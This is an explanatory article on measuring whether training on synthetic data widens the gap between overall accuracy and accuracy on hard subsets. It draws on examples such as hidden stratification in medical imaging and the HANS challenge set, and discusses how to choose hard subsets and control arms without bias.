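# Measuring whether synthetic training data closes or widens the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on hard subsets

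## Why overall accuracy can hide a failing subset

Synthetic data is training data that a machine-learning model generates, in place of examples that people write or collect. Developers use it because human-written datasets are slow and expensive to produce, while a language model can generate a very large number of examples from a few demonstrations. They usually judge the outcome by overall accuracy, which is the share of a general test set that the trained model answers correctly. Overall accuracy does not show whether the model improved as much on difficult cases as it did on average.

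In an experiment of this kind, a generator model produces synthetic data, and a task model trains on that data and then takes the test. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, say that a task model has a blindspot when it performs worse on some non-random subset of its possible inputs than it does in general. The subset must be non-random because every model makes mistakes, and anyone could collect them afterwards and call them a subset. The inputs in a blindspot, such as X-rays of one type of fracture, have something in common besides the model's errors.

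An evaluator measures a blindspot by choosing a fixed set of examples from it, called the hard subset, and scoring the model on them separately. The gap is overall accuracy minus accuracy on the hard subset, in percentage points. A model that scores 90% overall and 60% on the hard subset has a gap of 30 points.

### The weighted average

Suppose that the hard subset is a slice of the general test set and makes up a share *w* of it. Let *H* be the accuracy on the subset and *E* the accuracy on everything else. Overall accuracy *A* is then a weighted average:

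*A* = (1 − *w*)*E* + *wH*

A change in *H* affects overall accuracy only in proportion to *w*. Suppose a subset makes up 2% of the test and its accuracy falls from 60% to 40% after training. This lowers overall accuracy by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. If accuracy on the other 98% rises from 90.6% to 92.0%, overall accuracy still rises from about 90% to 91%. Anyone who looks only at overall accuracy sees a modest improvement, although the gap between overall and subset accuracy has grown from 30 points to 51. Even if the subset's accuracy had fallen from 60% to zero, overall accuracy would have lost only 1.2 points.

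Overall accuracy can hide a failing subset through dilution, where the test set contains the failing cases but too few of them to move the average. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, found an extreme case in a model that sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant. Its accuracy was 5% on one group of 738 images. The test set held 68,496 images, so classifying all of that group correctly would have raised overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

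Absence is worse than dilution. The general test set contains almost no difficult cases, so *w* is close to zero and *A* is practically equal to *E* whatever happens to *H*. An evaluator can deal with dilution by scoring a slice of the existing test set on its own, but with absence there is no slice to score. The evaluator has to build a challenge set, a separate collection of examples that exposes one suspected weakness.

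### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The best-known examples of dilution come from medicine. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. If a dataset records only the broad label, evaluators cannot measure accuracy on each type separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

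The most worrying case is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, was 0.87 (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, but 0.77 among patients without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set came with a drain. The model therefore did best on patients already being treated and worst on those whose untreated condition threatened their lives. This pattern is consistent with the model looking for the drain, a heuristic, or shortcut, that gives the right answer on most of the data and the wrong one on the hard subset.

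A drain is a spurious correlate, a feature that accompanies the label in the data without being part of what the label means. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list three other typical causes of hidden stratification: low prevalence, subtle visual features and poor label quality. In a hip-fracture dataset, a model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, a less common type, and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It therefore detected about 98.6% of the 605 fractures that were not subtle, so the subtle ones lowered the overall detection rate by about half a percentage point.

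In a set of limb X-rays, poor labels hurt a model's performance on degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of cases of the disease were labeled "abnormal", and the model trained on those labels reached an AUC of 0.76 on such cases, against 0.91 for abnormal images as a whole. Degenerative disease made up 43% of the abnormal class, so even a large failing subset can go unnoticed. Rare subsets are also not always hard. Images showing metal hardware made up 11% of the class, and the model reached an AUC of 0.98 on them.

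Low prevalence causes problems in training as well as in testing. Standard training minimises the average error over all examples, so a rare subclass has little influence on what the model learns. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a family of simple linear classifiers. As the rare subclasses' share of the data approaches zero, the standard classifier's accuracy on its worst subclass also approaches zero, while a method that minimises the error of the worst subclass keeps that accuracy close to 100%. The paper distinguishes this imbalance from inherent hardness, where a subclass looks so much like the wrong class that no model can do well on it. Synthetic data could in principle reduce an imbalance by supplying the missing cases, but it would not remove inherent hardness.

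In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and its overall accuracy was 0.87 on 22,281 test images. Across groups defined by hospital records, such as sex, age, race or other findings, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, and men and women differed by one percentage point. When a clustering algorithm formed the groups instead, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. In the worst group, the model labelled nearly every image positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other images. Some of the spread in accuracy reflects how common the condition was, which varied from 8% to 61% between groups. But sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects, does not depend on prevalence, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.98.

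Routine checks by demographic group can miss a failing subset. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found no significant association between race and missed abnormalities in mammograms. But architectural distortion, a puckering of the breast tissue, raised the risk of a miss, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

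### Natural language inference, MultiNLI and HANS

The standard example of absence comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is, "contradiction" that it is false, and "neutral" that the premise doesn't settle it. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman built MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 such pairs in ten genres, from telephone calls to travel guides. They took the premises from existing texts and asked crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each, one per label.

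People who write freely seldom reorder the words of a sentence to make a new one. MultiNLI therefore has very few pairs like the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The premise does not entail the hypothesis, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, in any order, gets the pair wrong.

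McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, call this shortcut the lexical overlap heuristic. They built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to detect it and two narrower versions of it. They also counted how often each of the three gives the right or wrong answer in MultiNLI's training data. The counts for the broader heuristics include those for the narrower ones.

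| Heuristic | What the model assumes | A pair where it fails | Training pairs in favour | Training pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of the premise's words is true | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise is true | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
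| Constituent | Any complete phrase in the premise's grammar is true | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 counterexamples are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the shortcut and learn a second one about negation to handle these cases.

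In a similar count, Zhang and Pavlick found that 241 of 391,722 pairs, or 0.06%, contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same make-up would contain about six such pairs. A model could go from getting all six right to getting them all wrong and lose only 0.06 percentage points of overall accuracy.

HANS supplies the missing cases. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic works and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so random guessing scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The strongest, Google's language model BERT, scored about 84% on MultiNLI itself. On the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail, the models mostly scored below 10%. Crowdworkers also found HANS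 harder than MultiNLI, but they did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so the heuristics are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) repeated the BERT experiment ten times and got average accuracies of 84% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS. The 52% also hides a failing subset. BERT answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS pairs, which implies roughly 97% accuracy on the half where the heuristics succeed and 7% on the half where they fail. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that they tested without further training, scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS, a gap of 9 points compared with BERT's 32.

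### The hypothesis that synthetic data reinforces blindspots

Zhang and Pavlick hypothesized that if a task model learns the lexical overlap heuristic from human-written text, it may learn it more firmly from text written by a similar model. They expected further training on synthetic data to raise a model's overall accuracy but lower its accuracy in the blindspot. They reasoned that synthetic data is less diverse than the original, and so likely to follow the heuristic more closely.

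A generator trained on MultiNLI has had very few counterexamples to learn from, and it may produce even fewer. It may also mislabel the ones it produces. If prompted for a pair in which the premise entails the hypothesis, it could produce the doctor and actor pair from the example above, and the task model would then train on the wrong label. Such data would not correct a task model that already relied on the same shortcut, and accuracy on a general test set would not reveal the damage.

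Other research makes parts of this explanation plausible. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), generative models over-represent the most common patterns in their training data, so their output tends to lose the rare ones. A model can also pick up a generator's habits from text unrelated to those habits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on number sequences often made a student model more likely to show the preferences of the model that wrote them. This finding is at most indirect support, because a preference for a colour is very different from a reasoning error.

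Synthetic text also seems to help more when the model that generated it resembles the model being trained. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on equal amounts of text from four generators. Its own text helped most, followed by text from a larger model of the same line. Text from a more capable Qwen model with a different training recipe helped less, and text from a Llama model of similar size often did harm. They conclude that self-generated text amplifies what a model already knows. They measured this on general benchmarks. On a blindspot, self-generated text could help or hurt, since a model may have learned a shortcut and also have knowledge it doesn't use that would let it do better. McCoy and colleagues suspected this was true of BERT. Earlier work had shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects,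 yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that simply swap subject and object.

There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A model does not always come to rely on a pattern in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, edited suspected shortcuts out of MultiNLI sentences and checked whether the model's answers changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested, but RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same task, depended on only six. Human-written data also has biases, as the counts from MultiNLI show. Zhang and Pavlick, whose experiment only partly supported their hypothesis, point out that a large generator has broad knowledge of the world from its earlier training, which may correct some of the biases that people write into their examples.

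## Choosing the hard subset and fixing it in advance

To test whether synthetic data closes or widens the gap, an evaluator has to choose the hard subset before training and use the same one for every model. A test set has so many possible subsets that, between any two training runs, the gap will widen on some and narrow on others by chance. An evaluator who chooses the subset after seeing the results can therefore find support for either conclusion.

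Evaluators obtain hard subsets in five main ways. They build examples where a known heuristic fails, keep the test items that a model gets wrong when it sees only part of the input, select examples by attributes recorded with the data, run an algorithm that searches for groups of examples on which a model does poorly, or collect the starting model's own errors.

### Building examples where a heuristic fails

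McCoy and colleagues built HANS by writing 30 sentence templates and having a program fill in the words. One template yields "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". Each template's grammar determines the label, so nobody has to judge the 30,000 pairs one by one.

The design also rules out other explanations for a wrong answer. The nouns and verbs all make sense together, because a model could reject "The book read the student" for being absurd. Where a template depends on how a verb behaves, the verb appears at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI's training data, so the model has had a chance to learn that behavior.

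The 15 templates where the heuristics fail form the hard subset. The other 15, where the heuristics succeed, are a necessary check because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 100% on the hard subset. The average depends on which templates the researchers wrote. BERT got 49% right when the hypothesis repeated the "if" clause of the premise, and 0% when it repeated the other clause. Such a challenge set covers only the weaknesses its builders suspected, and it doesn't measure how often these sentences occur in ordinary use.

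### Keeping what a partial-input model gets wrong

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) took the hard subsets in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* from the test sets of MultiNLI and SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are photo captions. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI because crowdworkers had left clues to the label in their wording. For example, they often used negation to write a contradiction and general words such as "animal" to write an entailment.

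The items this classifier got wrong became the hard subset, which for SNLI is known as SNLI-hard. The best of three full models scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set and 72.7% on the hard subset, a gap of 13.8 points. This method uses human-written sentences, and the evaluator doesn't need to know what the shortcut is.

Filtering with a partial-input model removes only the shortcuts that model can find. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items it had previously missed. In one case, adding the word "camera" was enough for the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. The most similar training examples included captions of children smiling at cameras. A task model could therefore improve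 on SNLI-hard by learning a subtler shortcut. Filtering can also create shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if an evaluator removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

### Using recorded attributes

Many datasets record facts about each example, such as a patient's age or the time of a photograph. An evaluator can combine these facts with the labels to form groups, then measure the model's accuracy on each. For example, if most training photographs of birds also show sky, a bird detector may detect birds in empty skies, so "sky without a bird" is a natural hard subset. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the predefined groups.

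Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used timestamps to choose the hard subset in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*. They trained a model on daytime pictures from wildlife cameras to recognise whether an animal was present. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.71 on daytime pictures and 0.07 on night pictures.

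Group membership does not depend on any model's errors, so the measurement is easy to repeat. But the measurement can only reveal problems that someone thought to record. Bissoto and colleagues showed this by adding two artificial marks to chest X-rays, each more common on images of diseased patients. They treated one mark as recorded and the other as unknown. Grouping the images by the recorded mark did not reveal the much larger differences in accuracy that the other mark caused.

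### Running a subgroup-discovery algorithm

A discovery algorithm looks for failing groups that nobody has recorded. Domino, an algorithm that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*, works in three steps:

1. A pretrained model such as CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings, and CLIP can place phrases in the same space.
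2. A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction from the model under test.
3. Domino averages the embeddings in each cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and finds the phrase closest to what remains. This phrase describes how the cluster differs from the rest of its class.

In the second step, the probability that an image with embedding *z*, true label *y* and predicted label *ŷ* belongs to cluster *j* is proportional to

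*P*(*j*) × *P*(*z* | *j*) × [*P*(*y* | *j*) × *P*(*ŷ* | *j*)]^γ

The evaluator sets γ. A high value produces clusters where the model makes the same kind of error, but the images may have little in common. With a low value, the images in each cluster are similar, but the model may perform well on them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known failing group. It found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In some of the others it may have found a different real weakness, but a search that finds nothing is still poor evidence that a model has no failing group.

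The worst of many clusters will have low measured accuracy partly by chance. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore fitted the clusters on validation data and applied them to separate test data. In an experiment on synthetic data, the hard subset would also change with each newly trained model if membership depended on the model's predictions. The evaluator can avoid this by turning the cluster's description into a plain rule, such as "skies without birds", and asking people to sort the test images by it.

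### Collecting the starting model's own errors

The easiest way to choose a hard subset is to run the starting model on a test set and keep every item it gets wrong. The starting model then scores 0% on this subset, so almost any other model will do better.

The size of this effect can be estimated from an experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the seed. Each run scored about 84% on 9,815 test examples, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Take two of these runs, A and B:

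- Run A gets about 16% of the examples wrong, or roughly 1,570.
- The two runs disagree on 6.9% of the examples.
- Since they are equally accurate, B corrects as many of A's errors as it makes new ones. B can therefore be right and A wrong on at most half of the disagreements, or 3.45% of the examples.
- As a share of A's errors, this is 3.45 / 16, or about 22%.

Run B can thus score up to about 22% on A's errors although it trained on identical data, which would make the gap appear to shrink from 84 points to 62. If B had trained on synthetic data, an evaluator might have attributed the improvement to that data. This effect is regression to the mean. A result selected for being extreme is usually less extreme when measured again, because luck contributed to it.

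A real-data control does not fully solve the problem. Both arms will correct some of the starting model's errors, but an arm that changes more answers will tend to correct more of them, even if the changes are random.

The remedy is to select the hard items with one set of models and measure accuracy with others. An evaluator can train several copies of the starting model with different seeds, keep the items that most of them get wrong, and exclude those copies from all measurements. The "before" score must therefore come from a fresh copy too. If only one copy exists, other models of similar ability can make the selection. Items that many runs miss are also more likely to be truly hard. In the BERT experiment, all 100 runs failed on the same 526 examples, about a third of a typical run's errors.

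Researchers who choose small subsets to represent a whole benchmark already separate selection from measurement. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) used 12 models to choose each subset and 6 others to check it. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) selected tasks using past runs and evaluated the selection only on later runs. In one of its datasets, two runs by different models had different outcomes on an average of 21% of the tasks, so luck could have a large effect on which tasks are selected.

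### Test sets that penalise the selecting model

Changing the seed removes the luck of a single run, but every copy still inherits the weaknesses of the same pretrained model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this with 18 language models and four datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Using one model at a time as a filter, they trained many simple classifiers on its representations of the text and discarded the test examples that the classifiers usually got right.

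Filtering with the strongest model left no model above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90%. Filtering also penalised models that shared a pretrained model with the filter, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the two copies separately. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when tested this way, and none rose. The researchers saw signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a test set that people wrote to fool particular models. In its later rounds, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large, which the writers were trying to fool, scored well below it.

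Using a model to build a test does not always bias the test for or against that model. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used language models to generate tests of code security, compared these models' results with those of models that had no part in generating the tests, and found no systematic bias. This may differ from the result of Phang and colleagues because generating a test is different from filtering one by a model's errors.

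If every arm of an experiment starts from the same model, all arms share the penalty, so it distorts the size of the gap more than the comparison between arms. The penalty is a greater problem when the experiment compares model families. Selecting hard items also limits what a low score means. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked linguists to write test sentences in 30 languages and kept those that were hardest for current models. The best model's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.36. That score cannot show how often models misjudge ordinary sentences.

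### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Selecting items because models get them wrong also selects items with wrong labels. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test labels are wrong and a model scores 90%, so it has 1,000 apparent errors. If the model gave the true answer to 180 of the mislabelled items, mislabelled items make up at least 18% of its apparent errors, compared with 2% of the whole test set. A perfect model could score no more than 82% on a hard subset made up of those errors.

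Some of the 526 examples that every BERT run got wrong probably have wrong labels. In one, the premise states that 58% of a company's hospital beds lie empty. The hypothesis adds "said the report", and the dataset labels it an entailment, although the premise mentions no report. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern across the MultiNLI and SNLI test sets, where five people had labelled each item. The stronger the filtering model, the less those people agreed about the items that remained. Low agreement can mean that an item is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which. Discovery algorithms have the same problem, since poor labels can also lower a model's score on a cluster.

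An audit can separate these cases. At least three new annotators label every hard item, mixed with an equal number of ordinary items for comparison. They do not see the old labels or any model's answers. They should not recheck only the items that one model missed, because corrections could then only raise that model's score. The evaluator corrects or removes items with clearly wrong labels and scores the ambiguous ones separately. For ambiguous items, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more votes and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers will split.

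Careful design can prevent some ambiguity. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard, so that educated speakers would largely agree on what is grammatical. They excluded Kurdish because it has two competing standards.

### Real and synthetic test cases

The hard subset should contain real items, or at least items that people have checked. If a language model writes both the training data and the test, the same shortcuts may work in both. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found evidence of this. A BERT classifier that saw only SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI's test items, but 88% on items that GPT-4 wrote. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on another model's hypotheses than on SNLI's. HANS avoids this problem even though a program generated it, because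 people wrote the templates and determined the labels.

Synthetic test cases can still help when a subgroup has too few real examples. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to produce chest CT scans for a given sex, age group and diagnosis. They estimated how well COVID-19 classifiers performed on each subgroup, once from 16,761 real images and once from 71,037 synthetic ones, and compared both estimates with results on a separate set of 71,037 real images.

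| Real images of the subgroup in the small test set | Average error in MCC, small real test | Average error in MCC, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The synthetic images gave better estimates for small subgroups and worse ones for large subgroups. This result probably overstates how good the synthetic estimates are, because the reference set came from a pool in which 72% of the images had been used to train the generator. The generator was also poor at producing the requested age group, which a separate classifier recognised, out of five, in only 37% of the images. The classifiers under test had been trained on real images. A classifier trained on this generator's images might do well on the synthetic test because its training and test images share the generator's quirks, so an experiment on synthetic training data would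 need a different generator for its test cases.

The quality of the generator matters a great deal. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, made the same comparison for intensive-care records. Synthetic patients from their best generator gave a more accurate estimate than the small real test set in 72% to 84% of subgroups, depending on the dataset and task. With the earlier version of that generator, the figure was below half for both tasks in one of the two datasets. Again, the reference patients came from the generator's training data.

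Editing real examples may be safer than inventing new ones. Hashemi and colleagues had a wildlife test set with 864 daytime pictures and only 100 night ones. On this set, a model trained on daytime pictures scored slightly higher than one trained on both kinds (0.705 to 0.694). When the researchers added night pictures that a generator had made from daytime ones to the test set, the model trained on both kinds scored higher (0.642 to 0.591). Real night pictures gave almost the same result (0.645 to 0.603). But training the generator required real night pictures from the same cameras, and a general image model with hand-written prompts performed very poorly. The researchers also checked that the edited pictures' embeddings resembled those of real night pictures, but in a second experiment, on detecting objects in driving scenes, this check did not fully capture the loss of fine detail.

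### What to fix before training

An evaluator should settle and write down the following before any arm begins training:

- The membership rule, in words that another person could apply, with a saved list of the items. If models helped to select the items, the record should name them, and none of them should supply a reported score.
- The size of the subset. At an accuracy of about 60%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 10 points for 100 independent items and 3 points for 1,000. Items from one template or one patient are not independent, so the number of templates or patients matters too.
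- The labels, after an audit, with a rule for ambiguous items.
- A validation half and a test half. The evaluator uses the validation half for decisions such as when to stop training, and the test half only for the final result. All items from one patient, premise or template belong in the same half.
- A check for overlap with the generator's prompts, including any examples in them, and with its training data where that is available. The search should cover paraphrases and shared templates as well as exact copies. HANS has been public since 2019, so a recent generator may have trained on it. If nobody can rule this out, the evaluator can write new items under the same rule and keep them private. Once the synthetic data exists, it needs the same check before training starts.

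## Choosing the training runs to compare

After fixing the hard subset, the evaluator trains several copies of one starting model on different data and gives them all the same tests. Each training condition is an arm of the experiment. If the evaluator trained only one model on synthetic data, a change in its scores could come from the synthetic data or simply from more training.

Most experiments need at least four arms. The scores in this table are hypothetical.

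| Arm | Further training | Overall accuracy | Hard-subset accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Real-data control | 20,000 real examples | 84% | 48% | 36 points |
| Synthetic | 20,000 synthetic examples | 84% | 43% | 41 points |
| Biased synthetic | 20,000 synthetic examples chosen to fit the heuristic | 78% | 10% | 68 points |

Training on synthetic data widened the gap by 11 points here. But training on real data widened it by 6, so we can attribute only the other 5 points to the data being synthetic.

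### What each arm is for

Zhang and Pavlick's hypothesis is about how the starting model's scores compare with the scores after training on synthetic data. This comparison also matters to a developer who has a model and a generator but no additional real data. However, it cannot separate the effect of synthetic data from the effect of further training.

A control run on real data makes it possible to separate the effect of synthetic text from the effect of further training. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a small Llama model on text it had generated itself, and its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell substantially. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection also lowered the score substantially, so the first result alone does not show that the synthetic text was responsible.

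Real data can do more damage than synthetic data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared language models fine-tuned, or trained further, on text from people and from other models. In one condition, human text raised the harmfulness scores of two Llama models by 1.93 and 0.90 points, while synthetic text raised them by an average of 0.06 and 0.01, possibly because the human text changed the models' output more and so undid more of their earlier safety training.

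The evaluator also has to decide which real examples the control should use. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) first trained baseline models on real data, then trained them further on mixtures that were 0% to 50% synthetic. The 0% mixture serves as a real-data control, but its examples came from the baseline's training data. This puts the control at a disadvantage, because the synthetic examples were new to the model. An evaluator can avoid this by setting aside some real examples for the control before training the baseline.

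A control run with fresh real examples shows what a developer would gain by collecting more real data. If the generator was trained on real data that the task model has never seen, a second control should train the task model directly on that data. Otherwise, an improvement from synthetic data might only mean that the generator passed on information from those examples.

The biased arm is a positive control, a condition that should cause the harm under study. If its hard-subset accuracy doesn't fall, the experiment probably cannot detect the harm, so a steady score in the ordinary synthetic arm doesn't show that the ordinary synthetic data is harmless. A common reason for this failure is a floor effect. A starting model that scores 4% on the hard subset can lose at most 4 points, no matter how strongly the new data reinforces the heuristic.

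An extreme positive control shows only that the hard subset can detect extreme harm. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) used two strengths of bias by planting irrelevant features in 10% or 90% of the training data. In one example, most of the correct answers contain a random date. An evaluator could similarly train several runs on data that is increasingly biased toward a heuristic, to find the weakest bias that the hard subset can detect.

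### Matching the arms

The training runs should differ in the source of their data and as little else as possible. In *When Does Synthetic Pose Data Help?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate people's joints in photographs, using either 1,589 real images or the same images plus 479 synthetic ones. Adding the synthetic images raised the score from 0.746 to 0.761 out of 1. But the second model was trained on 30% more images and, because both runs made the same number of passes over their data, its weights were also updated more times. Shen and colleagues therefore do not credit the synthetic images with the improvement, which they say is also small enough to be run-to-run variation.

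They propose either repeating the real-only arm's images until it has had as many updates as the mixed arm, or removing one real image from the mixed arm for every synthetic one added. Repetition keeps all the real data but matches only the amount of training, while replacement also matches the number of distinct images but discards some real data.

Shen and colleagues also tried to test whether filtering the synthetic images helped. The filtered and unfiltered images came from separate generation runs and differed in number, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of filtering. For a fair test, they recommend generating one pool of images and comparing a filtered selection from it with a random selection of the same size.

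Label proportions need matching because they can change a hard-subset score on their own. If half of the synthetic examples are labeled "entailment", compared with a third of the real ones, the model may learn to answer "entailment" more often whatever the sentences contain. Its accuracy would then fall on the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail, even though it relied no more on word overlap than before.

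The number of examples can be a poor measure of a training set's size, because examples vary in length and can repeat one another. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found that synthetic questions and answers tended to be longer than human ones. Alemohammad and colleagues matched their arms by tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, removed synthetic texts that closely resembled each other or the human texts in the comparison.

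Synthetic and real training sets of the same size may still differ in difficulty. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), image classifiers consistently recognised more of the synthetic examples than of matched real ones. Synthetic data may lower accuracy on the hard subset because it is easy or repetitive, so an experiment that first removes those properties could miss the harm. It makes sense to match what the experimenter controls, such as the number of examples, the labels and the training steps, but leave the generator's output as a developer would use it. A filtered version can be tested as a separate arm.

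The evaluator should use the same real validation set to choose settings, such as the learning rate and stopping point, for every arm. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found image classifiers that did well on held-out synthetic images and poorly on real ones. A developer who chose between models using only synthetic images would miss this problem. Every arm should also get the same amount of tuning, since an arm tuned twenty times has an advantage over one run with the default settings.

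### Adding, replacing or training in two stages

A developer can add synthetic data to the real data, replace some of the real data with it, or train on the two in sequence. Each option tests a different effect, and results from one may not apply to the others.

Developers usually add synthetic data to the real data, since few would throw real data away. The composition of the mixture matters as well as its size. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) compared adding a group-balanced synthetic set to all the real images with choosing synthetic images to balance the whole mixture. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the first method gave high worst-group accuracy but lowered the average across groups.

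Replacing real examples with synthetic ones keeps the total fixed and shows how useful a synthetic example is compared with a real one. Ashok and May did this on eight datasets for checking claims and answering questions. Replacing up to 90% of the human-written examples barely reduced performance, but replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. In a closer test, with 5,000 training examples for most datasets, models trained on 97.5% synthetic data (125 human-written examples out of 5,000) did better than models trained on synthetic data alone, across all datasets and three seeds.

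Ashok and May also estimated an exchange rate between the two kinds of data. They trained models on purely synthetic sets of different sizes *x* and fitted a curve to the models' scores *y*:

*y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁ log *x*

Ashok and May then added 200 human-written examples to a synthetic set and used the curve to estimate how large a purely synthetic set would have to be to reach the same score. On WANLI, a natural language inference dataset, matching the 200 human examples would take more than 17,000 additional synthetic ones. They warn against taking such numbers literally, because some lie far beyond the sizes they tested.

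They did not score a hard subset, and their test examples came from the same datasets as the human training examples, so it is unknown whether the 90% figure would hold for hard cases. An evaluator could fit one curve to overall accuracy and another to hard-subset accuracy. If it took many more synthetic examples to match a human example on the hard-subset curve than on the overall curve, synthetic data would be a poorer substitute on hard cases than on average.

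In two-stage training, the model usually learns from synthetic data first and real data second. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, show mathematically why the order can matter. In their setting, real and synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs, but a slightly different rule produces the synthetic labels. Let *w*₁ be the real rule, *w*₂ the synthetic one, and *p* the synthetic share of a mixed training set. With enough data, a linear model trained on the mixture settles on a compromise between the two rules:

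*w* = *w*₁ + *p*(*w*₂ − *w*₁)

A model trained on the mixture has a remaining error on real data proportional to *p*²*D*, where *D* is the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. More data with the same mixture does not reduce this error. If the model instead trains on synthetic data first and then on enough real data, the second stage removes the synthetic rule's influence and the error can approach zero.

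*D* is an average over all inputs, so it can hide a failing subset just as overall accuracy can. If two rules agree almost everywhere but disagree completely on 2% of inputs, *D* may be small, and most of the error that mixing causes would fall on that 2%.

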